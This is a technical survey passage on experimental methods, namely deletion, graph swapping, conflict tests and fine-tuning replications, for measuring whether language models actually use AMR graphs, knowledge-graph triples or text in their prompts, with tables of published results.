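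### Swapping AMR graphs

If G′ is the graph of another sentence, the effect of adding the right graph to the text splits into two parts:

$$S(T,G)-S(T)=\big[S(T,G)-S(T,G')\big]+\big[S(T,G')-S(T)\big]$$

The first bracket is the benefit of having the right graph instead of the wrong one. The second is the effect of adding an unrelated graph to the prompt. Suppose a model scores 78 with text alone, 75 with the right graph and 70 with another sentence's graph. Deleting the graph shows only that it lowers the score by 3 points. Swapping it suggests that the right graph's content raises the score by 5 points, but that having any graph in the prompt lowers it by 8.

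The split is imperfect because a mismatched graph, such as one about money funds next to a sentence about Obama, can itself affect the output. The model might copy a name from it, which would make the first bracket too large. It might also notice the mismatch and ignore the graph, even though it would have used the right one. Swapping in a graph of similar length and topic makes the mismatch less obvious, but also makes it easier to mistake one sentence's facts for the other's. Wrong answers that contain something found only in the swapped graph are direct evidence that the graph affected the output, so it's worth counting them.

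### Making the text and the graph disagree

In a conflict test, the text supports one answer and the graph another, so the model's answer shows which one it followed. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of such tests called ConflictQA. Its graphs are small pieces of a knowledge graph rather than AMR graphs. A knowledge graph is a database of facts in the form of triples such as (Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City).

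The simpler half of ConflictQA has 802 questions that can be answered from either the text or the triples alone. Each question comes with about two triples and a few hundred tokens of text based on Wikipedia. To create a conflict, the researchers had GPT-4o invent a plausible wrong answer, then either put it into the triples or had GPT-4o write an encyclopedia-style passage supporting it. The prompt included a warning that the sources might disagree.

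| GPT-5.1 | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources right | 90.17 | 87.28 |
| Triples wrong | 46.74 | 32.05 |
| Text wrong | 68.45 | 51.88 |

Wrong triples lowered GPT-5.1's F1 by about 43 points, twice as much as wrong text did. All twelve models in the study lost more from wrong triples than from wrong text. Qwen3-8B lost 64 points from wrong triples and 10 from wrong text, while GPT-3.5 lost 34 and 26.

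F1 doesn't directly count which side a model took, because a model can give both answers. In one of the study's examples, GPT-4o says that Nixon died in "Los Angeles, New York City". An answer like this has perfect recall but only 50 per cent precision, for an F1 of 67, and it gets no credit for exact match. Assuming that every answer is fully right, fully wrong or a list of both, the two scores give a rough breakdown for GPT-5.1:

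| | Right answer only | Both answers | Wrong answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples wrong | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| Text wrong | 52% | 25% | 23% |

By this estimate, GPT-5.1 followed only the triples about half the time, followed only the text a little more than a quarter of the time, and gave both answers the rest of the time. Some of the wrong answers are probably ordinary mistakes, since the model also made mistakes without a conflict.

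The model may also have known some of the right answers from training, which the researchers didn't check. That knowledge would raise the score in both kinds of conflict, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it means the model was probably even more easily misled on facts it didn't know.

### Order and step-by-step reasoning

Each score above is the average of two runs, one with each order of the sources. The order mattered a lot for some models. When the triples were wrong, Qwen3-8B's F1 was about 20 points higher if the correct text came first. GPT-5.1's F1 was about 5 points lower with that order, and o3-mini's changed by less than 1 point. If a conflict test uses only one order, a preference for the first or last source could therefore look like a preference for text or graphs.

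Asking for step-by-step reasoning shifted some models towards the text. It raised exact-match scores for 11 of the 12 models when the triples were wrong. Results were mixed when the text was wrong, with GPT-5.1 improving but weaker models such as Qwen3-8B making more mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that models' reasoning often justified their choice by pointing to the detail in the text. In the Nixon example, GPT-4o switched for this reason from giving both cities to giving only Los Angeles, the wrong one.

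A different prompt almost eliminated the preference in some models. It has the model first list every possible answer with an explanation, and then choose between them. Zhao and colleagues designed it to improve accuracy, but it also brought the two kinds of conflict closer together:

| Model | Direct prompt: triples wrong | Direct prompt: text wrong | List first: triples wrong | List first: text wrong |
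|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.4 | 70.4 | 63.3 | 63.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 54.6 | 62.7 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| o3-mini | 51.0 | 66.7 | 57.4 | 57.8 |

So these models' preference for triples depends on how the prompt asks for the answer, and the same could well be true of a preference for text over AMR.

The kind of question also matters. ConflictQA has 430 questions that require combining both sources, and on these, wrong text lowered F1 more than wrong triples did for eight of the twelve models. The two drops are harder to compare here because they start from different scores. Without conflict, GPT-5.1 scored 67 on the version used to test wrong triples and 89 on the version used to test wrong text.

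### Triples, tables and plain text

A second conflict test fixes some of these problems. In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) started from 12,000 pairs of contradictory claims, each claim with its own written evidence. They either left the evidence as text or had GPT-4o-mini convert it into triples, a table or a Wikipedia-style infobox, choosing the format at random. They asked each model every question 16 times without evidence and discarded the questions it could answer from memory. They randomised the order of the evidence and recorded whether each answer supported one claim, the other or both.

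The ten models tested generally favoured text and triples over tables and infoboxes. Their answers mentioned both claims only 3 to 24 per cent of the time when the formats differed, and more often when both pieces of evidence were plain text. The models followed triples or tables over text more often when the triples or tables had more entries.

That last finding makes ConflictQA's result more surprising, because answers there followed the triples over the text even though the triples were very short. The answer may have been easier to find in a triple, which states it outright, than in the text, which may mention it once in a passage about something else. In the Nixon example, the passage is mostly about Los Angeles. A fairer comparison would pair the triple with a single sentence, such as "Richard Nixon died in New York City".

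### Why deletion and conflict can give opposite answers

Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4's score fell steeply when they deleted the text and barely changed when they deleted the graph. ConflictQA seems to show the opposite, but the experiments differ in too many ways for their results to contradict each other.

ConflictQA's questions need only a short fact, which a knowledge-graph triple states directly. An AMR graph re-encodes a whole sentence but leaves out wording that Jin and colleagues' tasks need. GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5.1 are also very different models.

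The two tests could disagree even with the same model and task, because they measure different things. For example, two models might both be able to answer every question from either source, but one always follows the triples if there are any, while the other always follows the text.

| Change to the prompt | Model that follows triples | Model that follows text |
|---|---|---|
| Triples deleted | no loss | no loss |
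| Text deleted | no loss | no loss |
| Triples wrong | every answer wrong | no loss |
| Text wrong | no loss | every answer wrong |

A conflict test can distinguish these models where deletion can't, but it shows only what a model does when its sources disagree. A model might normally combine the text and the graph, and rely on just one of them only when it detects a contradiction. ConflictQA's warning about inconsistent sources makes this more likely.

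### A conflict test for AMR

AMR makes it easy to have the graph contradict the text. In the graph for "Obama receives Netanyahu", swapping the labels ARG0 and ARG1 makes Netanyahu the host while keeping the concepts, length and notation the same. The experimenter then asks the model who the host is.

The sentence needs reversing too, because a model may think that one of the two is the more likely host. This gives four prompts for each item. Suppose that over many such items, the model names the first person (here Obama) this often:

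| | Graph has Obama as host | Graph has Netanyahu as host |
|---|---|---|
| "Obama receives Netanyahu" | 98% | 80% |
| "Netanyahu receives Obama" | 20% | 3% |

Reversing the graph changes the answers by an average of 17.5 points (18 in the first row and 17 in the second), while reversing the sentence changes them by an average of 77.5 (78 and 77). This model mostly follows the text, but the roles in the graph also affect its answers, and neither length nor notation can explain that effect.

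Each item should describe an event that would still be plausible with the roles swapped. Otherwise, a model might use common sense alone to reject the swapped graph, such as one in which a ball chases a dog. Half the prompts should put the graph first, and the scorer should count answers that name both people as a separate category. With 200 items, four versions and two orders, the test takes 1,600 model calls.

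Another 400 calls, giving the model each version of the graph without the sentence, would show whether it can read the roles at all. If it can't name the host from the graph alone, it may be following the text only because it can't use the graph.

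## Testing models that have been trained to read the graph

A small drop in performance when the graph is removed may show only that the model never learned the notation. Similarly, a reader given an English text and a translation into a language they can't read loses nothing when the translation is taken away, however good it was. In *SR-LLM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this objection to Jin and colleagues' results, arguing that AMR rarely appears in language models' training text.

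The objection applies to the broader conclusion that graphs can't help language models at all. It doesn't change the result for the model in the experiment, which did no better with the graph.

It is also only partly right, because untrained models can read some AMR. The small models that Raut and colleagues tested could rebuild much of a sentence's meaning from its graph, and in Min and colleagues' prompting experiment, GPT-4o judged 70 per cent of HANS pairs correctly from graphs alone. But a model may get the gist of a graph without reading it well enough to benefit from it. Researchers can test this by putting the graph in a more familiar format or by training the model to read AMR.

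### Triples and Python instead of AMR

In *Revisiting Structured Representation Use in LLM*, Chudoba, Wiktorski and Alyaev compared AMR with Python code and with RDF, a standard format that represents facts as triples of subject, relation and object. They expected models to read code more easily because it makes up about 5 per cent of the training data of models such as PaLM.

The experiment used 500 examples from each of four datasets: WMT16, PAWS, Pubmed45 and AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by topic. GPT-4o-mini wrote the representations in all three formats. Five models, from the 2-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 to GPT-4o-mini, then did the tasks with both the text and one representation. The prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant context. The table averages the published scores over the five models.

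| Dataset | Text only | With AMR | With RDF | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT16 (BLEU) | 27.6 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| PAWS (F1) | 72.1 | 72.4 | 74.0 | 73.1 |
| Pubmed45 (F1) | 59.1 | 65.4 | 72.6 | 71.8 |
| AG News (F1) | 78.4 | 75.4 | 77.9 | 76.5 |

The format made a large difference only on Pubmed45, where RDF beat AMR by 7 points on average and by 10.6 for GPT-4o-mini. Even there, gpt-oss-20B, which had the best text-only score, did slightly worse with any of the three formats than with text alone.

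The wording of the prompt mattered more than the format. Chudoba and colleagues also tested AMR with the original AMRCoT wording, and the average on Pubmed45 was 53.4, 12 points lower than with their own prompt. Granite scored 19.2 with one wording and 59.6 with the other. Some of the models' apparent difficulty with the notation may therefore come from the instructions.

The comparison also favours RDF and Python, because GPT-4o-mini probably makes more mistakes when it writes AMR. Even the larger GPT-4o wrote AMR poorly in Li and Fowlie's test. Chudoba and colleagues checked that each representation's syntax was valid, but not that its meaning was correct. The AMR scores may therefore be lower because the graphs contained more errors, even if the models could read all three formats equally well. A cleaner test would use a program to convert gold AMR graphs to triples and Python, so that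 all three had the same content.

### Describing the graph in English

Zhang and colleagues turned the graph into English sentences. A program splits the graph into triples and fills in a template for each one, such as "person is the doer of the action". GPT-4o-mini then rewrites the results as natural English, for example "One person saw something".

They tested this on ten tasks with three models. Besides AMR, they used syntax trees and first-order logic, and they mostly report averages over the three. The table gives the average change in score compared with text alone, calculated from their results.

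| Model | Original notation added | English description added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.2 | +2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.1 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.3 | −0.1 |

This supports the objection less strongly than it first appears to. The notation hurt all three models and the descriptions helped two of them, but the prompt for the rewriting step included the original sentence as well as the templates. Llama therefore got a second account of the sentence from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, which could have helped even if the graph contributed nothing.

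GPT-4o-mini gained nothing from descriptions it had polished itself, which fits this explanation. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' view that stronger models need the extra structure less. To distinguish between the two explanations, an experimenter could have GPT-4o-mini explain each sentence without seeing a graph, then give Llama that text instead of the polished description.

Chudoba and colleagues found less benefit from English descriptions. Compared with plain triples, these lowered scores by about 3 to 4 points on WMT16 and Pubmed45 and raised them by less than a point on PAWS.

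Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test with 70 faulty AMR graphs for PAWS. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 3 points when the prompt included the graphs and by 6 when it included English descriptions of them. The larger drop with descriptions would be expected if the model reads English more easily than AMR, but the 3-point difference is only about two of the 70 answers.

### Training on text and graphs together

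The other remedy is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task. General language models can learn the notation this way. *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models such as LLaMA-3.2 and Gemma-2 can match specialised AMR parsers after training with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

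Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all ten tasks at once, with up to 10,000 examples per task. One version trained on text alone, one on text with a representation, and one on an equal mixture of the two. They then tested each version with and without the representation in the prompt. Here are the F1 scores for two of the tasks:

| Training examples | PAWS, text | PAWS, both | SNLI, text | SNLI, both |
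|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 68.9 | 64.1 | 35.5 | 35.4 |
| All with a representation | 65.3 | 75.4 | 36.7 | 56.6 |
| Half and half | 68.7 | 81.0 | 36.5 | 54.9 |

The version trained on text alone did worse on PAWS when the prompt also included a representation. The other two versions did much better. The paper's headline gain of 12.38 points on PAWS comes from the bottom row, and training on the mixture beat training on text alone on every task. Taken at face value, these results confirm the objection that the representations help once the model has learned to use them.

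However, Zhang and colleagues trained with one random seed and one learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step changes the weights. They also tried training the model on a gigabyte of AMR, syntax trees and logic before it saw any tasks. Adding AMR to the prompt then raised the average score by 0.6 per cent, whereas without this extra training it had lowered the score by 3.5 per cent. That change would be expected if AMR had lowered the score because the notation was unfamiliar. But after fine-tuning on the tasks, adding AMR lowered the score of the model with the extra training by 1.2 per cent and raised the score of the model without it by 11.6 per cent, which is hard to explain.

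### A stronger baseline removes the gain

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, reconstructing some of the details because the original code isn't public. They kept nine of the ten tasks and left out Logic, because they couldn't recreate the training examples that Zhang and colleagues had generated with a language model. They used a specialised parser to produce the AMR graphs.

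They compared text-only training with the half-and-half mixture, on all nine tasks together and on each task separately. For each setup, they tried several learning rates, including the original study's, and kept the one that worked best on held-out examples. The original study's rate was never the best on these tasks. They then trained each setup with five random seeds.

Because the models were unfamiliar with the notation, some of them learned to produce sentences from gold AMR graphs before training on any tasks. These models could clearly read the graphs. They reached BLEU scores of about 46, close to the 47.4 of a leading specialised system, and still scored 43 to 44 after training on the tasks.

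The table compares the two studies' results for Llama trained on all the tasks together. The original study's scores with both representations are averages over AMR, syntax trees and logic.

| Dataset | Original, text | Original, both | Repeat, text | Repeat, both | Repeat, both with extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC (word senses) | 67.0 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 75.4 | 74.9 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 75.6 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 96.1 |
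| SNLI | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 | 90.2 |
| Pubmed45 | 78.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 72.4 |
| PAWS | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| AG News | 76.5 | 82.6 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| SPIDER | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 55.2 |
| CoNLL2003 (entities) | 75.8 | 76.7 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 92.4 |
| WMT16 | 29.1 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 27.4 |

The average gain from the graph falls from 7.4 points in the original to 0.1 in the repeat because the repeat's text-only models scored much higher. The repeat's models with graphs also beat the original ones on seven of the nine tasks. On SNLI, the original text-only model had an F1 of 35.5 after training on 10,000 examples, while guessing among the three labels would get about 33 per cent right. The repeat's text-only model scored 90.9, and even BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, reaches about 91.

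So the original study compared its graph-trained models with a baseline that performed very poorly. That baseline matched or beat the repeat's baseline only on Pubmed45 and WMT16, where the original gains were small (3.0 and 1.2 points).

Nguyen and colleagues attributed the original result to a faulty setup but couldn't identify the fault. Training may not have been the only problem, because Zhang and colleagues also report an F1 of only 40.6 on SNLI for GPT-4o-mini, which they didn't train. One of their printed SNLI prompts numbers the labels from 1 to 3 and requires the number as the answer, while another requires a number from 0 to 2. Scoring both with the same numbering would mark many correct answers wrong, though the mismatch may just be an error in the printed version. Zhang and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply.

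The repeat has 36 comparisons between text alone and text with AMR, across both models and both kinds of training. Nguyen and colleagues report two significant differences, one in favour of text alone (Qwen on SNLI) and one in favour of adding the graph (Llama on SPIDER). Chance alone would produce about two such differences in 36 tests at the usual threshold.

The published p-values don't quite match the published means and standard deviations. In an ordinary t-test on those figures, different cases come out as significant. The clearest are two for Qwen after joint training, where the graph raised the SPIDER score by 2.7 points and lowered the AG News score by 1.1. Both analyses show a few scattered differences in both directions.

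### Harder tasks and the limits of the repeat

Five of the text-only scores in the repeat were above 90, so the graph had little room to improve them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added four tasks with longer inputs: finding the participants in an event (RAMS), summarising news (CNN/DailyMail), adversarial inference (ANLI) and logical reading comprehension (LogiQA). They placed each sentence's graph directly after the sentence.

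Text-only scores on RAMS were between 44 and 50, which left plenty of room for improvement. Yet across the four tasks, models using the graph scored higher than text-only models in only three of 16 comparisons, the same in three and lower in ten. The largest gain was 1.5 points and the largest loss was 1.9, both on LogiQA. On ANLI, the models with the extra training stage scored about 1 to 2 points below the text-only models in every setup, so they didn't benefit from the graph even with more practice reading the notation.

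They also fed Llama the graph as vectors from a separate encoder. This was worth testing because Song and colleagues' translator had lost most of its benefit when it read the graph as a string. Two encoders gave no consistent improvement, although they ran each setup only once.

Five seeds are enough to rule out a 12-point gain on PAWS, where scores varied by only a few tenths of a point between seeds. But with a typical standard deviation of 1 point, a true gain of 1 point would usually go undetected. Llama's joint results on Pubmed45 varied by 5 to 7 points, so even a fairly large effect could go undetected there.

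The evidence on larger models is even more limited, because Llama-3.1-70B had only one run per setup. After joint training, it scored 1.2 points higher on average with graphs, mostly because of a 6.5-point gain on Pubmed45, the noisiest task. SPIDER is perhaps the most likely exception to the overall result, because all three models did better on it with graphs after joint training, by 1.2 to 2.7 points. But all three did slightly worse with graphs when trained on SPIDER alone.

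Nguyen and colleagues also note that they tested only AMR, didn't study the effect of parser errors and didn't add graphs to a model's initial training. Still, the most direct test of the objection went against it, because the graphs didn't reliably improve the models' answers even after the models had learned to read the notation. This agrees with the perplexity test, in which adding the graph's relations to its concepts made almost no difference.

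### Removing the graph from a trained model or training without it

For a model trained with graphs in its prompts, "removing the graph" can mean either deleting the graph from that model's prompt or training a separate model without graphs.

Suppose a model trained on text and graphs scores 85 when given both and 55 when given only the text. A second model, trained from the start on text alone, also scores 85. The removal loss is 30 points when the graph is taken out of the first model's prompt, but zero when a model is trained without graphs.

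Both results are correct. The first model relies heavily on the graph. It had a graph in every training example, so it might have learned to get the roles from the ARG labels and never learned to work them out from the English. But the second model learned to do the task just as well without a graph, so having the graph doesn't improve how well a model can do.

Let S with a subscript be the score of a model trained on the inputs in the subscript. The two losses are related as follows:

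$$S_{TG}(T,G)-S_{TG}(T)=\big[S_{TG}(T,G)-S_{T}(T)\big]+\big[S_{T}(T)-S_{TG}(T)\big]$$

The left side is the drop in performance from deleting the graph at test time. The first bracket is what the graph adds when each model is tested on the same kind of input it was trained on. The second is the penalty for giving the first model a kind of input it wasn't trained on. In the example, this penalty accounts for all 30 points of the drop.

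Min and colleagues report similar results. They trained separate BERT models on MNLI using text, AMR written out as text, or both, then tested some of them on types of input those models hadn't been trained on. The model trained on both had an accuracy of 0.83.

| Removed | Same model without it | Separate model trained without it | Loss at test time | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
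| Graph | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Text | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

Deleting the graph from the trained model's input lowered its score by 30 points, but a model trained without graphs scored slightly higher than the original. Deleting the text left the trained model close to the 0.33 expected from guessing, but a model trained on graphs alone scored 0.74, only 9 points below the original. The test-time losses therefore overstate how much BERT needed either representation.

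Adding graphs can also badly disrupt a model that hasn't trained on them. When Min and colleagues added graphs to the input of the BERT model trained on text alone, its accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.47. The objection about unfamiliar notation is therefore clearly right, at least for BERT. Training on graphs removed the disruption but produced no gain.

Researchers studying image classifiers had already met this problem. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes retraining the model after removing parts of the input. Without retraining, accuracy could fall because information was lost or because the altered images look unlike those the model was trained on. In the paper's experiments, accuracy fell far more without retraining than with it.

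Retraining is also limited as a test because it produces a different model. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that the remaining inputs may be able to replace the missing ones, so accuracy barely falls. One should expect this with a sentence and its graph. Unchanged accuracy after retraining without the graph therefore doesn't show that the original model ignored it.

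Nguyen and colleagues tested their AMR-trained models only with graphs in the prompt. Their results show that the graph adds little or nothing to what these models can achieve, but they don't show how much the models relied on it.

The two losses are closer when the model trains on a mixture, because its training then includes prompts without a graph. On PAWS, Zhang and colleagues found that deleting the graph at test time lowered the score by 12.4 points, and the model trained on text alone scored 12.1 points lower than the mixed model with the graph. On translation, deleting the graph lowered the score by 4.2 BLEU points, but the text-only model was only 1.2 points behind. The size of these gains is doubtful because the baselines were weak, but the translation results show that the choice of experiment can make a large difference even with mixed training.

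To measure both losses, an experimenter could train one model on a mix of prompts, with equal shares containing text and graph, text only, and graph only. Two more models would be trained on text alone and graphs alone. With five seeds each, this takes 15 training runs, plus a separate learning-rate search for each type of model. The experimenter should check the text-only scores against published results before interpreting a gain. The mixed model's score on graphs alone also shows whether it has learned to read them.

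## What a performance drop says about the inside of the model

Finkelshtein and colleagues say their deletion grids "shed light on the inner workings" of methods that combine language models with graphs. From a similar experiment, Jin and colleagues conclude more narrowly that text had "greater utility" for GPT-4 than AMR did. That conclusion is about scores, which an ablation measures directly. A model's inner workings are harder to infer from a grid, because models that compute their answers in quite different ways can have identical grids.

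### Three models with the same grid

Suppose a model has to name the guest in "Obama receives Netanyahu", and either the sentence or its graph is enough to identify him. A text-first model checks the sentence, and checks the graph only if the guest is missing from the sentence. A graph-first model does the reverse. A comparing model always checks both, and uses the answer from the sentence if they disagree.

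| Where the guest's name survives | Text-first | Graph-first | Comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence and graph | right | right | right |
| Graph only | right | right | right |
| Sentence only | right | right | right |
| Neither | guess | guess | guess |
| Both, but the graph has a different guest | follows sentence | follows graph | follows sentence |

The first four rows cover every way deletion can affect this fact, and the models perform identically in all four, so their scores are the same at every combination of cuts. The formula for redundant copies has no term for which copy a model tries first. Adding sentences or making finer cuts would make the score estimates more precise, but would not distinguish the models, because their true scores are equal.

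Yet when the prompt contains both the text and the graph, the text-first model uses only the text and the graph-first model uses only the graph. This is the difference the experimenter wants to know about.

This argument holds only if the text and the graph are equally easy to read. Suppose each model reads sentences perfectly but misreads one graph in five. Deleting the graph then raises the graph-first model's accuracy from 80 to 100 per cent, because it has to use the text, while the text-first model stays at 100. On the entity task, adding gold graphs to the text changed GPT-4's score by only 0.03 points. If GPT-4 reads graphs less well than English, it probably wasn't getting most of its answers from the graph, though it could still have been comparing the graph with the text.

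### Facts that appear more than once in a document

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, make the same argument about long documents. One of their questions is what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92 per cent, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. Covering any or all of these can't show which one a model used.

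They tested four models on facts that appeared at least twice in the input. For the questions each model had answered correctly, they covered either the place the benchmark lists as the source or every copy they had found.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct, listed source covered | Still correct, every copy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
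| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Between 41 and 56 per cent of the answers stayed the same when the researchers covered one copy of the fact but changed when they covered every copy. The samples are small and the researchers selected them for having copies, but covering random lines of the same area changed only 4 to 10 per cent of answers. Testing whether the model relies on a fact, rather than on one copy of it, therefore requires covering every copy.

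More elaborate deletion methods have the same problem. ContextCite, for example, deletes many random combinations of passages and estimates from the results how much each passage contributes. When Yuan and colleagues ran it, a listed source with copies elsewhere got only about a third of the credit that a unique source got, and the copies shared the rest.

### What a conflict test can and cannot separate

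The conflict test in the last row of the table of three models separates the text-first model from the graph-first model, but not from the comparing model.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used this kind of test to check whether models answer from the passages in the prompt or from memory. They replaced a date or number throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They took the false value as a sign that the model had used the passages and the original value as a sign that it had used its memory. Across six open models, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of answers came from memory by this criterion.

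Abbas and colleagues then tested whether deletion could identify answers that came from memory. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory above a randomly chosen answer from the passages, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on. They explain that deletion removes support for an answer without making the model choose between two sources.

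The conflict test is also limited in what it can show about prompts whose sources agree, because a model may handle conflicts differently. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, often behaved much like the comparing model. In about a quarter of cases, it gave the value from the passages, stated the value it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong. The smaller models almost never did this.

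The size of the contradiction also affects the result. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6 per cent of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and 16.3 per cent of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. An AMR conflict test should therefore include both plausible and implausible contradictions.

A copy of the altered information left elsewhere in the prompt can invalidate the test. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, so a passage in which 2016 had become 2029 could still have the title "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that took the year from the title looked as if it had used its memory. Correcting the titles roughly halved the measured rates of apparent memory use. An AMR graph with Wikipedia links has the same problem, because replacing "Obama" in the name leaves "Obama" in the link.

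### Prompts unlike anything in training

Even without redundancy, a drop in the score is hard to interpret, because the model may do worse on an incomplete prompt even if it didn't use the missing part to answer the complete one.

The image experiments behind retraining controls show how large this effect can be. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, a classifier is right 76.7 per cent of the time on intact images, but only 0.5 per cent of the time when 90 per cent of the pixels, chosen at random, are replaced by the average colour. A new classifier trained on images with the same damage reaches 63.5 per cent. So about 63 of the 76 points lost had to do with the images being unfamiliar, and only 13 with missing information.

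Retraining can also distort comparisons between methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that this image benchmark has a persistent "blurriness bias".

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that if a researcher removes words from the input to one finished model and the prediction changes, the removal certainly caused the change. The uncertainty is about what determined the new prediction.

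One example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure how important a word is, a researcher replaces it with BERT's blank token and records how much the prediction changes. But the training for this task never included a blank on its own, so the model's prediction for one depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. Each word's importance is therefore measured against an arbitrary baseline.

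A performance drop can depend on how words are removed as well as on the information lost. Hase and colleagues removed the same words in five ways, including deleting them, blanking them and replacing their vectors with zeros. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, BERT's accuracy was up to 10 points lower with zeros than with blanks. They then added damaged copies of the examples to the training data. This raised accuracy on damaged inputs by as much as 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between methods, while accuracy on intact inputs fell by an average of only 0.7 points.

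*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends the objection to methods that alter a language model's input in general, because the altered input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. This seems too strict as a blanket rule. A large language model was presumably trained on many sentences with missing words, so it may handle another without trouble.

This objection applies more to removing the text than to removing the graph. Deleting the graph and any mention of it leaves an ordinary request to translate a sentence, while deleting the text leaves a much stranger request to translate several lines of brackets. Confusion is therefore likely to increase the performance loss from removing the text but have little effect on the loss from removing the graph, which would make the text look more important by comparison.

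### Milder cuts, natural replacements and matched controls

The simplest way to keep the prompt close to normal is to remove less of it, such as one fact instead of half the tokens. The effect is then smaller and takes more test sentences to detect.

Replacing words with other natural wording is often better than leaving a gap. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a separate model to write the altered inputs, to keep them close to normal text. Different writing models gave consistent results, whereas other ways of replacing tokens didn't. According to the paper, natural inputs are especially important for models used off the shelf, as in most AMR experiments. In the Obama headline, the experimenter could replace "Netanyahu" with another politician's name instead of a blank. That changes the test, though, because the prompt then contains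 a wrong fact instead of a missing one.

Another way is to keep the damage and measure how much harm it does by itself. Yuan and colleagues did this when they tested a program that automatically finds and masks the copies of a fact. The program's masking lowered the share of surviving answers by 42 to 48 points. Masking the listed source plus the same amount of unrelated material changed that share by less than 5 points, so the amount of masked material can't explain the drop.

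AMR prompts allow an even closer control, which keeps the prompt the same and changes only the question. The experimenter removes Netanyahu's name from both the sentence and the graph, then asks either who the guest is or who the host is. Suppose accuracy falls from 95 to 20 per cent on the guest question and from 95 to 91 per cent on the host question. Both questions use the same damaged prompt, so confusion caused by the damage probably accounts for only about 4 of the 75 points lost on the guest question.

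Training on a mix of complete and incomplete prompts also helps, but none of these remedies solves the problem of the three models, because they would still have the same scores even if every shortened prompt were ordinary.

### What GPT-4 wrote about the graphs

Jin and colleagues checked by hand what GPT-4 wrote before its verdict on 50 random examples from PAWS. GPT-4 listed the graphs' similarities and differences with an F1 of 97 per cent (95 per cent precision and 98 per cent recall). But its verdict was consistent with the list in only 40 of the 50 examples (80 per cent). With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be from 67 to 89 per cent.

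They conclude that GPT-4 could describe the graphs but had trouble turning the description into a verdict. The verdict may instead have come partly from the sentences, which were also in the prompt. In the ten inconsistent examples, something other than the list must have affected the answer.

The 40 consistent examples don't show that the list produced the verdict. Suppose the list points to the right verdict 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 ignores it and gets 88 per cent right from the sentences alone. If the two kinds of error are independent, the list and the verdict agree when both are right or both are wrong:

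$$0.90 \times 0.88 + 0.10 \times 0.12 \approx 0.80$$

So a model that made no use of its list could reach the same 80 per cent.

The accurate lists are also ambiguous, because GPT-4 could have compared the English sentences and described the result in terms of the graphs. One way to check is to look in the lists for the parser's mistakes, which appear in the graphs but not in the sentences. If a list repeats one, GPT-4 must have taken that item from the graph.

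A model's citations can be wrong about where its answer came from. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the prompts asked for citations, and the four larger models gave them in 89 to 100 per cent of their answers from memory, about the same as in their answers from the passages. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 answers from memory cited a passage that contained the value in the answer.

A list that comes before the verdict is somewhat better evidence than a citation attached to an answer, because the list is already in the model's context when it generates the verdict. To test whether the model uses the list, the experimenter could reverse one entry, have the model continue from there, and see whether the verdict changes.

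### Attention to the graph

The probability a model assigns to an answer doesn't reveal much about where the answer came from either. Abbas and colleagues looked at six models' confidence in the disputed value when the passages were in the prompt. For five of them, using confidence to distinguish answers from memory from answers based on the passages worked no better than chance.

The best signal, with an average AUROC of 0.79, was how much the passages changed the model's predictions for that value. But this mostly measured what the model already knew. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. Likewise, a high score from graphs alone shows that a model can use the graph, but not that it does so when it also has the sentence.

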